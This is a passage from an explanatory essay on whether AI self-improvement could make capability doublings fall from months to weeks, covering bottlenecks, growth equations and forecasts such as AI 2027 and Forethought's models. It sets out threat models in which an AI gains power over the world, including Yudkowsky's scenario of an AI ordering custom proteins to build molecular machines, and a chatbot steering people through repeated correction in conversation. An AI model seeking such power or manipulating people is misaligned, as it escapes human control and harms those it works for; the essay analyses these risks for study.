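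Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks the same bottlenecks will make the effect smaller than people imagine. A commenter on the forum post *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be avoided. Nobody can, but a workaround saves no time until someone has found and built it, which may be slow.

In a scenario Yudkowsky described in 2013, an AI gains great material power by working out how to predict the shapes of proteins. It orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, uses them to build molecular machines, and soon no longer depends on human industry. He wrote that if thinking alone could solve protein structure prediction, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since become so good at predicting protein structures that its creators won a Nobel Prize in 2024,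 but molecular nanotechnology hasn't followed. Yudkowsky had in mind a general intelligence that would go on to design the machines, which AlphaFold, a specialised program, can't do. Still, there turned out to be many more steps between predicting protein structures and gaining that kind of power.

### Does control need prediction?

Intrinsic complexity is the one factor in Amodei's list that comes with a mathematical argument. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson set it out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023). In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every d days, starts at e and makes the forecast useless when it reaches E, the forecast is good for

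T = d × log₂(E/e)

days. With an error that doubles daily, measuring the starting conditions twice as accurately buys one more day. A thousand times the accuracy buys about ten days, and a million times buys about twenty. No measurement is perfect, and quantum uncertainty on the scale of atoms can grow until it affects things people can see. Weather simulations, Heninger and Johnson write, become worse than a guess from historical averages after about ten days. Unlimited intelligence can't recover information that the measurements never contained.

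They suggest that this may protect people from manipulation. Individual neurons sometimes behave chaotically, and if that chaos affects behaviour, even a superintelligence couldn't foresee how somebody would react to everything it might say. They acknowledge that it isn't known whether whole brains are chaotic in this way.

But controlling a system often takes much less than predicting it. A cyclist can't predict the gusts on the next kilometre of road but can still ride it, because small corrections keep the errors from growing. An insurer doesn't know whose house will burn down but can set premiums from the overall rate of fires. Heninger and Johnson themselves note that a chaotic system's statistics are often predictable even when its individual movements aren't. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that a capable planner would make plans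 "that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things".

To steer a chaotic process by correction, one has to keep observing it, react in time, and be able to push it, which already takes some power. A cyclist, for example, needs to feel the bicycle tilt and have hands on the handlebars. A chatbot meets these conditions in conversation because it reads each reply before choosing its next sentence. It wouldn't meet them if it tried to decide an election ten years away by sending one brilliant letter today. Chaos rules out such long-range plans, but it does little to stop a system that can intervene many times.

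### How much capability gets through?

Mathematics is the field where compute turns most directly into results. Yudkowsky described it in 2013 as limited only by its researchers' thinking speed, and cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of how deep the field had gone. A proof needs no laboratory or customers, and a program can check every step of a formal one. Extra compute can therefore solve more problems, as it did when o1 made more attempts at the olympiad exam, but a proof gives no one power over the world until someone finds a use for it.

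AI tools help programmers write much more code, but much of that gain doesn't reach users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete the programmer's lines raised the number of code changes by 40%. Adding interactive coding agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But MIT Sloan reports that the same developers started only 50% more projects and released 30% more software. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

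They attribute the loss to the work that people still do, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and anything below 1 means that the scarcer of the two holds back the result. To see how strict 0.25 is, suppose that AI and human effort start out equally important in the standard formula economists use:

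output = (½ × AI^(−3) + ½ × human^(−3))^(−1/3)

If human effort stays at 1 and AI effort rises from 1 to 2.8, output rises by 24%. If AI effort rises without limit, output rises by only 26%. Nearly all the available benefit has already arrived, and getting much more would require increasing the human part or having AI take it over. The estimate may not last if AI does take it over, because it describes how people worked with the tools of the time. A tool that could test and release its own software would change the formula.

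Cybersecurity has a similar chain from discovery to effect. AI has made it much easier to find flaws in software. In mid-2026, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported a forecast of roughly 66,000 recorded vulnerabilities for the year, more than 46% above the original forecast. The forecasters attributed the increase to AI-assisted discovery and changes in how people report flaws.

Attackers exploit very few of these flaws. The security firm VulnCheck identified 495 with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number recorded, according to its *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). A year earlier the ratio was 1.9%. Attackers are no more likely to exploit flaws that AI helped find. They had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

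Even when the percentage is stable, 1.4% of a larger total means more exploited flaws. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list of exploited ones in 2025 and 495 in the first half of 2026, about 12% more than half the 2025 total. The number of recorded flaws grew faster, so the ratio fell. Neither figure measures how much damage attackers did, since one flaw in a widely used program can matter more than a thousand in obscure ones.

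Defenders also have a backlog of discoveries. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its effort to find flaws in other people's software, but only 126 had become published vulnerability records by the time of VulnCheck's report. Somebody has to confirm each flaw, write a fix, and get users to install it.

Persuasion would be a more general route to power, because a system that could persuade people could use their money, access and authority. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports on conversations between 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people about 707 political issues. Larger models were more persuasive, but ten times the training compute added only about 1.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and a better prompt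 raised it by up to 27%. The most effective methods worked by increasing the number of factual claims the models made, but they also made those claims less accurate.

At that rate, a thousand times the compute would add about five points, so size alone won't soon make a model irresistibly persuasive. Specialised training is cheaper and works better, which puts persuasive AI within reach of people who can't afford the largest models. The experiments don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own interests, because people risk nothing by agreeing with a chatbot about politics. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise an earlier test for the same reason, since participants could lose at most a £20 bonus that would go to charity.

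### Power against rivals

Power also depends on what everyone else can do. Capability gains used against opponents may cancel out when the opponents make the same gains. A trading firm with a slightly better model of share prices can make a fortune, but the profit disappears once its competitors have the same model. Gains used against natural threats such as disease keep their value when others share them, since a vaccine protects a person just as well when the neighbours have it too.

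Chan and colleagues apply this to politics. The checks between states, between companies and between branches of government work only while no one can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the rest. A state with a modest lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one, particularly in cyberspace. If the technology spreads quickly, the checks may survive even very large gains in capability, and they may become stronger where defence is easier than attack. The value of a lead of a few months therefore depends on how fast capability is doubling.

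Even when attackers and defenders have the same capability, one side can have an advantage. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into each person. An attacker and a defender with the same AI would be equally good at design, but the attacker would still have the easier job. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both mostly digital and could speed up together, though defenders still depend on users to install each fix.

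### Narrow and broad capabilities

A system doesn't need to be good at everything to improve AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help make AI algorithms more efficient, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so progress in that research could accelerate while the economy hardly changes.

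The division depends on how easily results can be checked. A program can quickly check a proof, test a piece of code or measure whether a new algorithm runs faster, so AI systems can practise such tasks millions of times and learn from the results. It may take years to find out whether a factory manager made the right decision. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration would probably extend to much of mathematics and programming but leave other abilities far behind. They recognise that this division is too neat, and that progress in easily checked work might eventually spread to other work.

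Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much each gain in algorithms adds to them. Suppose AI algorithms become ten times as efficient, then ten times as efficient again. If the first gain makes AI systems 20% more useful to the economy and the second only 5% more useful, even a rapidly accelerating research programme may have a shrinking effect outside the laboratory. This could happen if good training data ran out for practical work but remained plentiful for programming.

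AI has had little visible effect on the economy so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Executives may not notice small changes in productivity. The survey also reflects broad capabilities and how firms use them, so it is weak evidence about whether AI research is speeding up.

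An AI system can take part in AI research with hardly any power beyond what its developer already gives it, mainly access to the code and to enough chips. So the self-improvement loop could run long before AI systems had much influence elsewhere. If the efficiency of AI algorithms began to double every month, the systems' power over the world would therefore not necessarily double every month too.

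## How does the self-improvement loop work?

AI systems do AI research by writing training code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. Their research raises algorithmic efficiency, so the same chips can run more AI researchers, or better ones, which then look for the next improvement. The loop can run inside a single company because it needs little more than code and chips.

Suppose the chips can run 1,000 AI researchers, who find a way to halve the computation each of them needs. The same chips can now run 2,000, so the next halving will come sooner unless it takes at least twice as much work.

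A company can use an efficiency gain to run more copies of a model or to build a better one. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, gives an example of each. GPT-3.5 Turbo roughly matched GPT-3.5 while using less compute, and GPT-4 was more capable. Developers usually get more excited about better models than about more efficient ones.

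The length of a round, which Ord calls the *generation time*, depends on what the AI researchers improve. Redesigning a scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools and organises its work, can take seconds. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades. The quickest improvements probably run out soon, because redesigning the scaffold doesn't change the model itself.

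### Turning chips into researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's compute could do the work of millions of researchers. They put OpenAI's capacity for running models at about ten trillion tokens a day. They take a day of research to be about 500,000 tokens, the average that models wrote in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. Dividing ten trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

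They took the method from Epoch AI, which in October 2025 estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% range of 400,000 to 300 million. The result depends heavily on what counts as a day's work:

| Measure of a day's work | Amount per worker | Number of workers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that models wrote in research runs of up to 8 hours | 500,000 tokens | 20 million | Chan and colleagues |
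| Text that GPT-5 needs for software tasks that take people 8 hours | 0.8–8 million tokens | 2.4–24 million | Epoch AI |
| Human thought at 380 words a minute for 8 hours | 240,000 tokens | 80 million | Epoch AI |
| Computation in a human brain over 24 hours | about 10^20 operations | about 100,000 | Epoch AI |

The largest figure in the table is 800 times the smallest. Most of the uncertainty comes from converting compute into human work, since the capacity figures behind the first three rows differ by only a factor of about two.

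All these numbers describe how much work the chips could do if the models were good enough. Epoch AI counts only tasks that AI can already perform. Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level AI researchers will cost about as much to run as today's systems, which may not be true at first. Forethought considers a system that has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would do only as much as a few thousand experts, roughly the workforce leading companies already have. The advantage would come later, as better software made the system cheaper to run.

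The models wrote 500,000 tokens in a working day, but matching a day of expert research might take more or fewer. The estimate also assumes that the company uses all of its capacity for running models on research and none on serving customers. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the company would still have 200,000 AI researchers.

### The growth equation

A huge workforce doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating, because discoveries may get harder more quickly than the workforce grows. Earlier models of economic growth implied that a larger research workforce would make an economy grow faster permanently. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this. As Forethought notes, the number of researchers grew exponentially during the twentieth century, while economic growth stayed roughly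 constant. In Jones's revised model, steady progress requires an ever-growing number of researchers, so long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows.

Chan and colleagues apply the same equation to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, which we can think of as the number of AI researchers that one chip can run. E is research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which the software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, or the improvement as a proportion of what the software can already do:

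growth rate = E^λ / A^β

This is Bostrom's ratio in a form that researchers can try to measure.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose a fixed team improves its software by 10% a month. Once the software is twice as good, the team will manage only 5% a month if β is 1, and about 7% if β is 0.5. If β is zero, the rate stays at 10% however good the software gets.

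The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the pace of research changes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many. The economist Trammell (2026) explains why research differs from manufacturing in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A second identical factory doubles output, but a second team that writes the same paper adds almost nothing. Researchers can also help one another, and λ would exceed 1 if this outweighed the duplication. Ord, however, assumes that λ is at most 1.

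λ could be higher or lower for AI researchers than for people. New copies of a model don't need years of training, and they can share code and experiment logs instantly, which makes them easier to coordinate. But they also share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could make the copies more varied, but would lose some of the convenience of having identical ones.

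### When does the loop accelerate?

In Jones's model, the researchers are people, and better technology doesn't directly create more of them. If their number stays fixed and β is above zero, the growth rate falls as A rises. Full automation changes this, because better software now increases the number of researchers. If each one needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many, so research effort is proportional to software quality:

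E = k × A

The constant k depends on how many chips the company has. Putting this into the growth rate gives

growth rate = (k × A)^λ / A^β = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate therefore rises as the software improves only if λ is greater than β. Economists usually write this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. The loop accelerates if r is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which is a different number but exceeds 1 in exactly the same cases.)

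The ratio r = λ/β is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort when both grow at steady rates. For software to grow at a constant rate, E^λ and A^β must rise by the same factor, so each doubling of effort must come with λ/β doublings of software quality. Under full automation, doubling software quality also doubles research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling of quality then adds enough effort to make the next one come sooner.

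Forethought illustrates the possible outcomes with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the chips can therefore run two researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers the second doubling takes, assuming that the number keeps growing by the same factor:

| Papers needed for the second doubling | Time the second doubling takes | Approximate r | Outcome |
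|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 months | 0.63 | Each doubling takes longer, and progress fades |
| 4 | 2 months | 1 | Every doubling takes equally long, so growth is exponential |
| 3 | 1.5 months | 1.7 | Each doubling takes less time, and progress accelerates |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, including the last, where each doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before. Progress can still accelerate despite these diminishing returns if the required work less than doubles each time the workforce doubles. Acceleration on a fixed stock of chips is a software intelligence explosion. It can't continue forever, because r has to fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

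r determines whether the loop accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how strongly. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2, r is 2, and each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 15%. If λ is 1.4 and β is 0.7, r is still 2, but each doubling raises the growth rate by 62%. We therefore can't work out from r alone how soon doublings would take only weeks.

Twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate in the equation by 2^λ but leaves r unchanged. Buying more chips once would therefore speed up a fading loop without stopping it from fading. A stock of chips that keeps growing, however, supplies new researchers even when the software doesn't improve.

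### Why feedback and automation aren't enough

Cunningham and colleagues point out that nearly all technologies contribute to their own improvement. This feedback makes progress faster than it would otherwise have been, but progress may still slow down. So AI helping to improve AI does not by itself show that an explosion is coming, though people sometimes take it as evidence of one.

Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways that better software affects its own progress. It affects the next discovery directly, with a strength of 1 − β, which reflects both the help that earlier ideas give later ones and the loss of the easy ideas. It also adds to the AI workforce, and this effect has a strength of λ under full automation. Without more people or chips, software's percentage growth rate rises only if these strengths add up to more than 1. If β is 0.8 and λ is 0.6, the sum is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.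 Software that is 1% better then improves only 0.8% faster in absolute terms, so its percentage growth rate falls.

AI may differ from earlier technologies in how much of the research it can do. A better chip speeds up only part of the work of designing the next one, and engineers do the rest. Similarly, when AI research is only partly automated, a 1% improvement in software raises total research effort by less than 1%. If it raises effort by 0.5% and r is 1.5, the strength of the loop is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is too low for the loop to sustain its own acceleration. If further automation raised the 0.5 to 0.8, the strength would be 1.2 and the loop would accelerate, even with the same r.

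Full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion either, though Good wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow. A machine that can design better machines makes research effort depend on software quality, but it doesn't make r greater than 1. If r were 0.63, as in the first row of the toy model, each machine would still design a better one, but each doubling would take about one and a half times as long as the last.

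Even a fading loop could start with a burst of progress. If a company with a few thousand researchers suddenly had a few million, its research effort would rise a thousandfold. With λ at 0.5, software would improve about 32 times as fast. Forethought guesses more cautiously that full automation might initially cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two months. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on whether r is above or below 1.

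### Can numbers replace talent?

The equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough mediocre researchers always equal one brilliant one. In the equation's simplest form, the AI researchers never become cleverer, and better software only lets the chips run more of them. Ord therefore calls the process a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion.

Chan and colleagues also consider software improvements that produce more capable systems instead of more copies. To keep the same equation, they assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Cunningham and colleagues model quality and quantity separately, with an exchange rate between them. Figures they take from older work imply that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies.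 At that rate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, would be worth about 11 to 120 copies of the older model. That may be reasonable for sorting documents, but no number of copies is enough for a proof that depends on an idea the older model would never have. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the exchange rate is out of date and combines two studies that used different tasks and models.

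If talent matters more than numbers, a workforce of 20 million may achieve less than its size suggests, because the millionth copy of a model may add very little. But each improvement in the model's ability would then matter more than the equation allows, and the loop could accelerate even if estimates based on the number of researchers put r below 1. Ord regards the labour explosion as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could work on their intelligence as well as their efficiency. His argument is fair only if additional copies are as useful as the equation assumes.

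Trammell doubts that they would be. No number of engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over. A constant λ would wrongly imply that enough researchers could make progress at any speed. At any given time, a project can absorb only a limited amount of research effort. Raising that limit takes what Trammell calls parallelization technology, such as an accurate simulator of the factory or a better system for coordinating teams of AI agents.

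If this technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, r > 1 is still enough for an explosion. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. In Trammell's model, r > 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient.

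Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time. Researchers could then see how many agents can work on the problem before additional ones mostly repeat the others' work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

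## How could doubling times fall from months to weeks?

Doubling times could fall to weeks gradually, if each doubling comes a little faster than the last, or abruptly, if progress jumps to a much higher speed when AI systems take over the research. Chan and colleagues work through an example of the gradual route, using the growth equation for a fully automated loop on a fixed stock of chips.

### Nine doublings in 17 months

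They set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages of central estimates for three fields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to A^0.39. Whenever efficiency doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.

The quantity that doubles here is training efficiency, meaning algorithmic efficiency in training models rather than in running them. Software improvements currently double it about every 4.5 months, and Chan and colleagues use this figure for the first doubling. The second takes 76% of 4.5 months, or 3.4 months, and so on. Together, the first n doublings take

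4.5 × (1 − 0.76^n) / (1 − 0.76) months

which comes to about 17 months for nine of them. The table compares this series with one in which ideas get harder to find more quickly, with β at 1.75 and everything else unchanged.

| Doubling | Efficiency reached | Length if β = 1.01 | Time since the start | Length if β = 1.75 | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
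| 2nd | 4 times | 3.4 months | 7.9 months | 5.7 months | 10 months |
| 3rd | 8 times | 2.6 months | 10.6 months | 7.3 months | 18 months |
| 4th | 16 times | 2.0 months | 12.6 months | 9.3 months | 27 months |
| 5th | 32 times | 6.6 weeks | 14.1 months | 12 months | 39 months |
| 6th | 64 times | 5.1 weeks | 15.2 months | 15 months | 54 months |
| 7th | 128 times | 3.9 weeks | 16.1 months | 19 months | 73 months |
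| 8th | 256 times | 2.9 weeks | 16.8 months | 25 months | 98 months |
| 9th | 512 times | 2.3 weeks | 17.3 months | 31 months | 129 months |

By the end of the accelerating series, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. At today's pace, a year brings 12/4.5, or about 2.7, doublings. At ten times that pace, those 2.7 doublings together take about five weeks. The average speed-up over the whole series is smaller, since its nine doublings take 17 months, compared with about 40 months at today's pace.

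If the series never ended, all its doublings would fit into about 19 months, and the equation would reach infinity at that point. Chan and colleagues say this can't happen, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. As in the halving series, however, the doublings become short before that point, when software is only a few hundred times as efficient as today's.

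If β is 1.75, each doubling takes about 27% longer than the last, and nine take nearly eleven years. The returns to research effort, r, are then 0.80, compared with 1.39 in the accelerating case. A value of 0.80 is within the 90% uncertainty range for two of the three fields, so it isn't an extreme assumption. After ten months, an observer would see a fourfold gain in the fading case and nearly an eightfold gain in the accelerating one. A year later, the equation for the accelerating case would already have reached infinity, while the fading case would be partway through its fourth doubling. Ord warns that feedback loops near the borderline are extremely sensitive to small differences, and that the available measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy.

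How quickly doubling times shrink also depends on λ, even if r stays the same. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, which is a strong assumption. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.36, r is still 1.39, but each doubling takes 91% as long as the last. Nine doublings take 28 months, and the ninth still lasts about two months. Doubling times reach two weeks only after more than three and a half years, when software is millions of times as efficient as at the start.

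The example is cautious in one respect. It starts at today's speed, although full automation could add a huge workforce at once.

### A jump at the start

The simulations in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, begin with a jump in research labour. They assume that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gives the company 900 times as much research labour.

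Progress speeds up much less than 900-fold, because the company has no more compute for experiments than before and its researchers duplicate some of one another's work. In a simple version of the model, labour and compute matter equally. Making the researchers 30 times as fast speeds up progress by the square root of 30, or about 5.5 times. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by only 2.8, because of the duplication, for a total speed-up of about 15 times. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers range from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden choose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements.

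In these simulations, software counts as having doubled when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled every three months on this measure. They estimate that training efficiency alone has doubled about every six months, but they count a better model as worth more than a second copy of the old one. If progress becomes eight times as fast, the first doubling takes 11 days. Doublings in weeks would therefore begin on the day of full automation, before the loop had completed one round.

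Whether progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump depends on the feedback, r. Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and estimate about a 60% chance of further acceleration. With all parameters at their medians, most of the speed comes from the jump, and the second doubling takes only about 3% less time than the first. In the simulations r also falls as software approaches its limits, and in the median case it drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to those limits, measured in doublings.

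To estimate how far away the limits are, Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning. They suppose that training the AI researchers takes 10^28 operations, while a human brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. Matching human learning would then improve training efficiency 10,000-fold, though they allow for a gain anywhere from a hundredfold to a millionfold. They add a further factor of 10^4 to 10^10 for learning better than people do. For instance, the brain gets far too little data for its size by the Chinchilla recipe, because gathering enough would take thousands of years. People also spend much of their lives learning things irrelevant to their jobs.

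Together these estimates imply that software could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress. Davidson and Houlden call the uncertainty massive and say the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork. The gains would be far larger than any on record. Epoch AI found that training a model like GPT-2 had become a hundred times as efficient in three years, but found no examples of much bigger gains.

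Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges:

| Amount of AI progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

They advise taking at most one significant figure seriously. A "year's worth" is a year of overall progress at the pace of 2020–2024, and they attribute half of that progress to additional compute. Since the simulation adds no chips, all the progress has to come from software. Three years' worth of overall progress therefore requires six years' worth of software progress.

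A sixfold initial speed-up would deliver this in a year even if progress never accelerated again. Under the chosen range, the probability of a speed-up at least that large is about 60%, close to the simulated 57%, so the one-year forecast depends mainly on the initial speed-up. The four-month forecasts depend more on feedback, because fitting ten years of progress into four months requires software progress at 60 times the recent pace, and no simulation starts at more than 32 times.

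Two variations give similar results. In one, developers use part of each improvement to shorten training, so that they can keep releasing new models as progress speeds up, and the probabilities hardly change. In the other, automation arrives gradually over five years, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%. That variation also assumes a higher r and more room for improvement, so the increase doesn't show that gradual automation is more explosive.

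### Milestones instead of doublings

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within a year. Its supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), estimates how long human researchers would need for each step toward superintelligence and how much AI would speed up that work. The forecast starts from a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does the programming in AI research as well as the best human engineer but much faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that it would speed up coding about 100-fold but software progress only fivefold, because researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for results.

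| Step | Time for human researchers alone (median) | Speed-up from AI at the start and end of the step |
|---|---|---|
| From superhuman coder to AI that matches the best AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times |
| From there to AI vastly better than any human AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times |
| From there to AI vastly better than people at every cognitive task | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times |

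The second step would take people 19 years. With a speed-up of about 80, a typical value between 25 and 250, it would take about three months. In the simulation, the median dates for the start and end of this step are four months apart. All three steps together would take people 118 years, but the median forecast for reaching superintelligence is about one year.

For the last step, the forecast's 80% range runs from 2.4 to a million years of human research. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, the 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. The one-year median is therefore much less certain than the dated scenario might suggest.

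AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a more detailed model that the same forecasters and their colleagues have since built. It treats coding separately from research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them. Once AI has automated coding, taste matters more because compute for experiments is scarce. The forecasters use the model to examine whether better taste alone can keep accelerating progress.

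In the median case, each doubling of the factor by which AI speeds up software research takes 20% longer than the last, so doubling times don't fall from months to weeks. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling took roughly 30% less time than the one before. The main reason for the change is a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. Doubling times do fall in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they fall at least as sharply as in the older model.

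A takeoff can be fast even without this kind of acceleration, because the new model also includes growth in the company's stock of chips. The model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the *AI 2027* median. With Lifland's settings, it gives a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in less than three years. Lifland raised these figures to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview from August, Lifland gave a median of two years.

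In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project began simulating the leading company's training runs, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts. One of its forecasters also sets a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for sequential research steps the model may have missed. All of these forecasts assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown by a government or company would make them wrong without revealing a flaw in the model.

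METR's critical note on the model, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), objects that a single setting can move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The setting controls whether each further doubling of the time horizon gets easier. This objection is about when a takeoff starts rather than how fast it is, but if the model can't narrow down the start, there is little reason to expect it to predict the speed precisely.

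Forethought's model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the *AI 2027* median. The two forecasts aren't independent, since Davidson and Houlden partly based their initial speed-up on surveys and estimates from *AI 2027*.

### Could the burst stop at ten?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that AI progress could go very far on software improvements alone. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and that a company with a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments. Better software would let the company keep adding AI researchers, but they would increasingly have to wait for compute.

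How soon this stops the loop depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate for AI research, so they use one from US manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. They say an elasticity that low would end a software-only explosion after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, or about three doublings.

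In the standard formula with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.7, ten times as much labour raises total research effort only 2.4-fold, and unlimited labour raises it only fivefold. Once labour has grown tenfold, a further 1% increase adds 0.27% to total effort, so r would have to be about 3.7 for the loop to keep accelerating.

Davidson and Houlden instead assume an elasticity of exactly 1, which is an important reason their forecasts are larger. At that value, extra labour is always useful. Before any loss from duplicated work, 900 times the labour raises research effort 30-fold, compared with about 4.5-fold at an elasticity of 0.7. Software could therefore improve by many orders of magnitude at an elasticity of 1, but only in a short burst at 0.7.

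Erdil and Barnett also note that new software and laboratory equipment have automated large parts of research without producing an explosion. They admit that all this evidence is low quality and that AI research might be unusual, but they consider an explosion through software alone unlikely by default. A factory is a poor model for an AI laboratory because an AI researcher may find a way to learn the same thing from a smaller experiment, while a factory worker can't redesign a machine to use a tenth of the steel. Even so, an elasticity of exactly 1 is no better supported than 0.7, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the elasticity's value is important.

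### How long does each round take?

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, but research proceeds in rounds because a model has to exist before it can help build the next one. Ord shows that proceeding in rounds changes which kinds of growth are possible.

Suppose every round takes three months and squares the software's efficiency. Starting from 2, efficiency goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. It doubles once in the first round, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, so within a year the doubling time falls from three months to 11 days. This growth is much faster than exponential, but efficiency is still finite at every date. The same is true whenever rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, because only a limited number of rounds fit into any period and each produces a finite gain.

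Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement shrink towards zero quickly enough. Rounds lasting 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, because their total length still grows without limit. If each round lasts half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a limited time, and even a small fixed gain per round would lead to infinity. Ord considers it highly unlikely that rounds can get arbitrarily short, so he regards growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity as the default for an accelerating loop.

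Doublings in weeks don't require rounds to last weeks, because

doubling time = length of a round / number of doublings in that round

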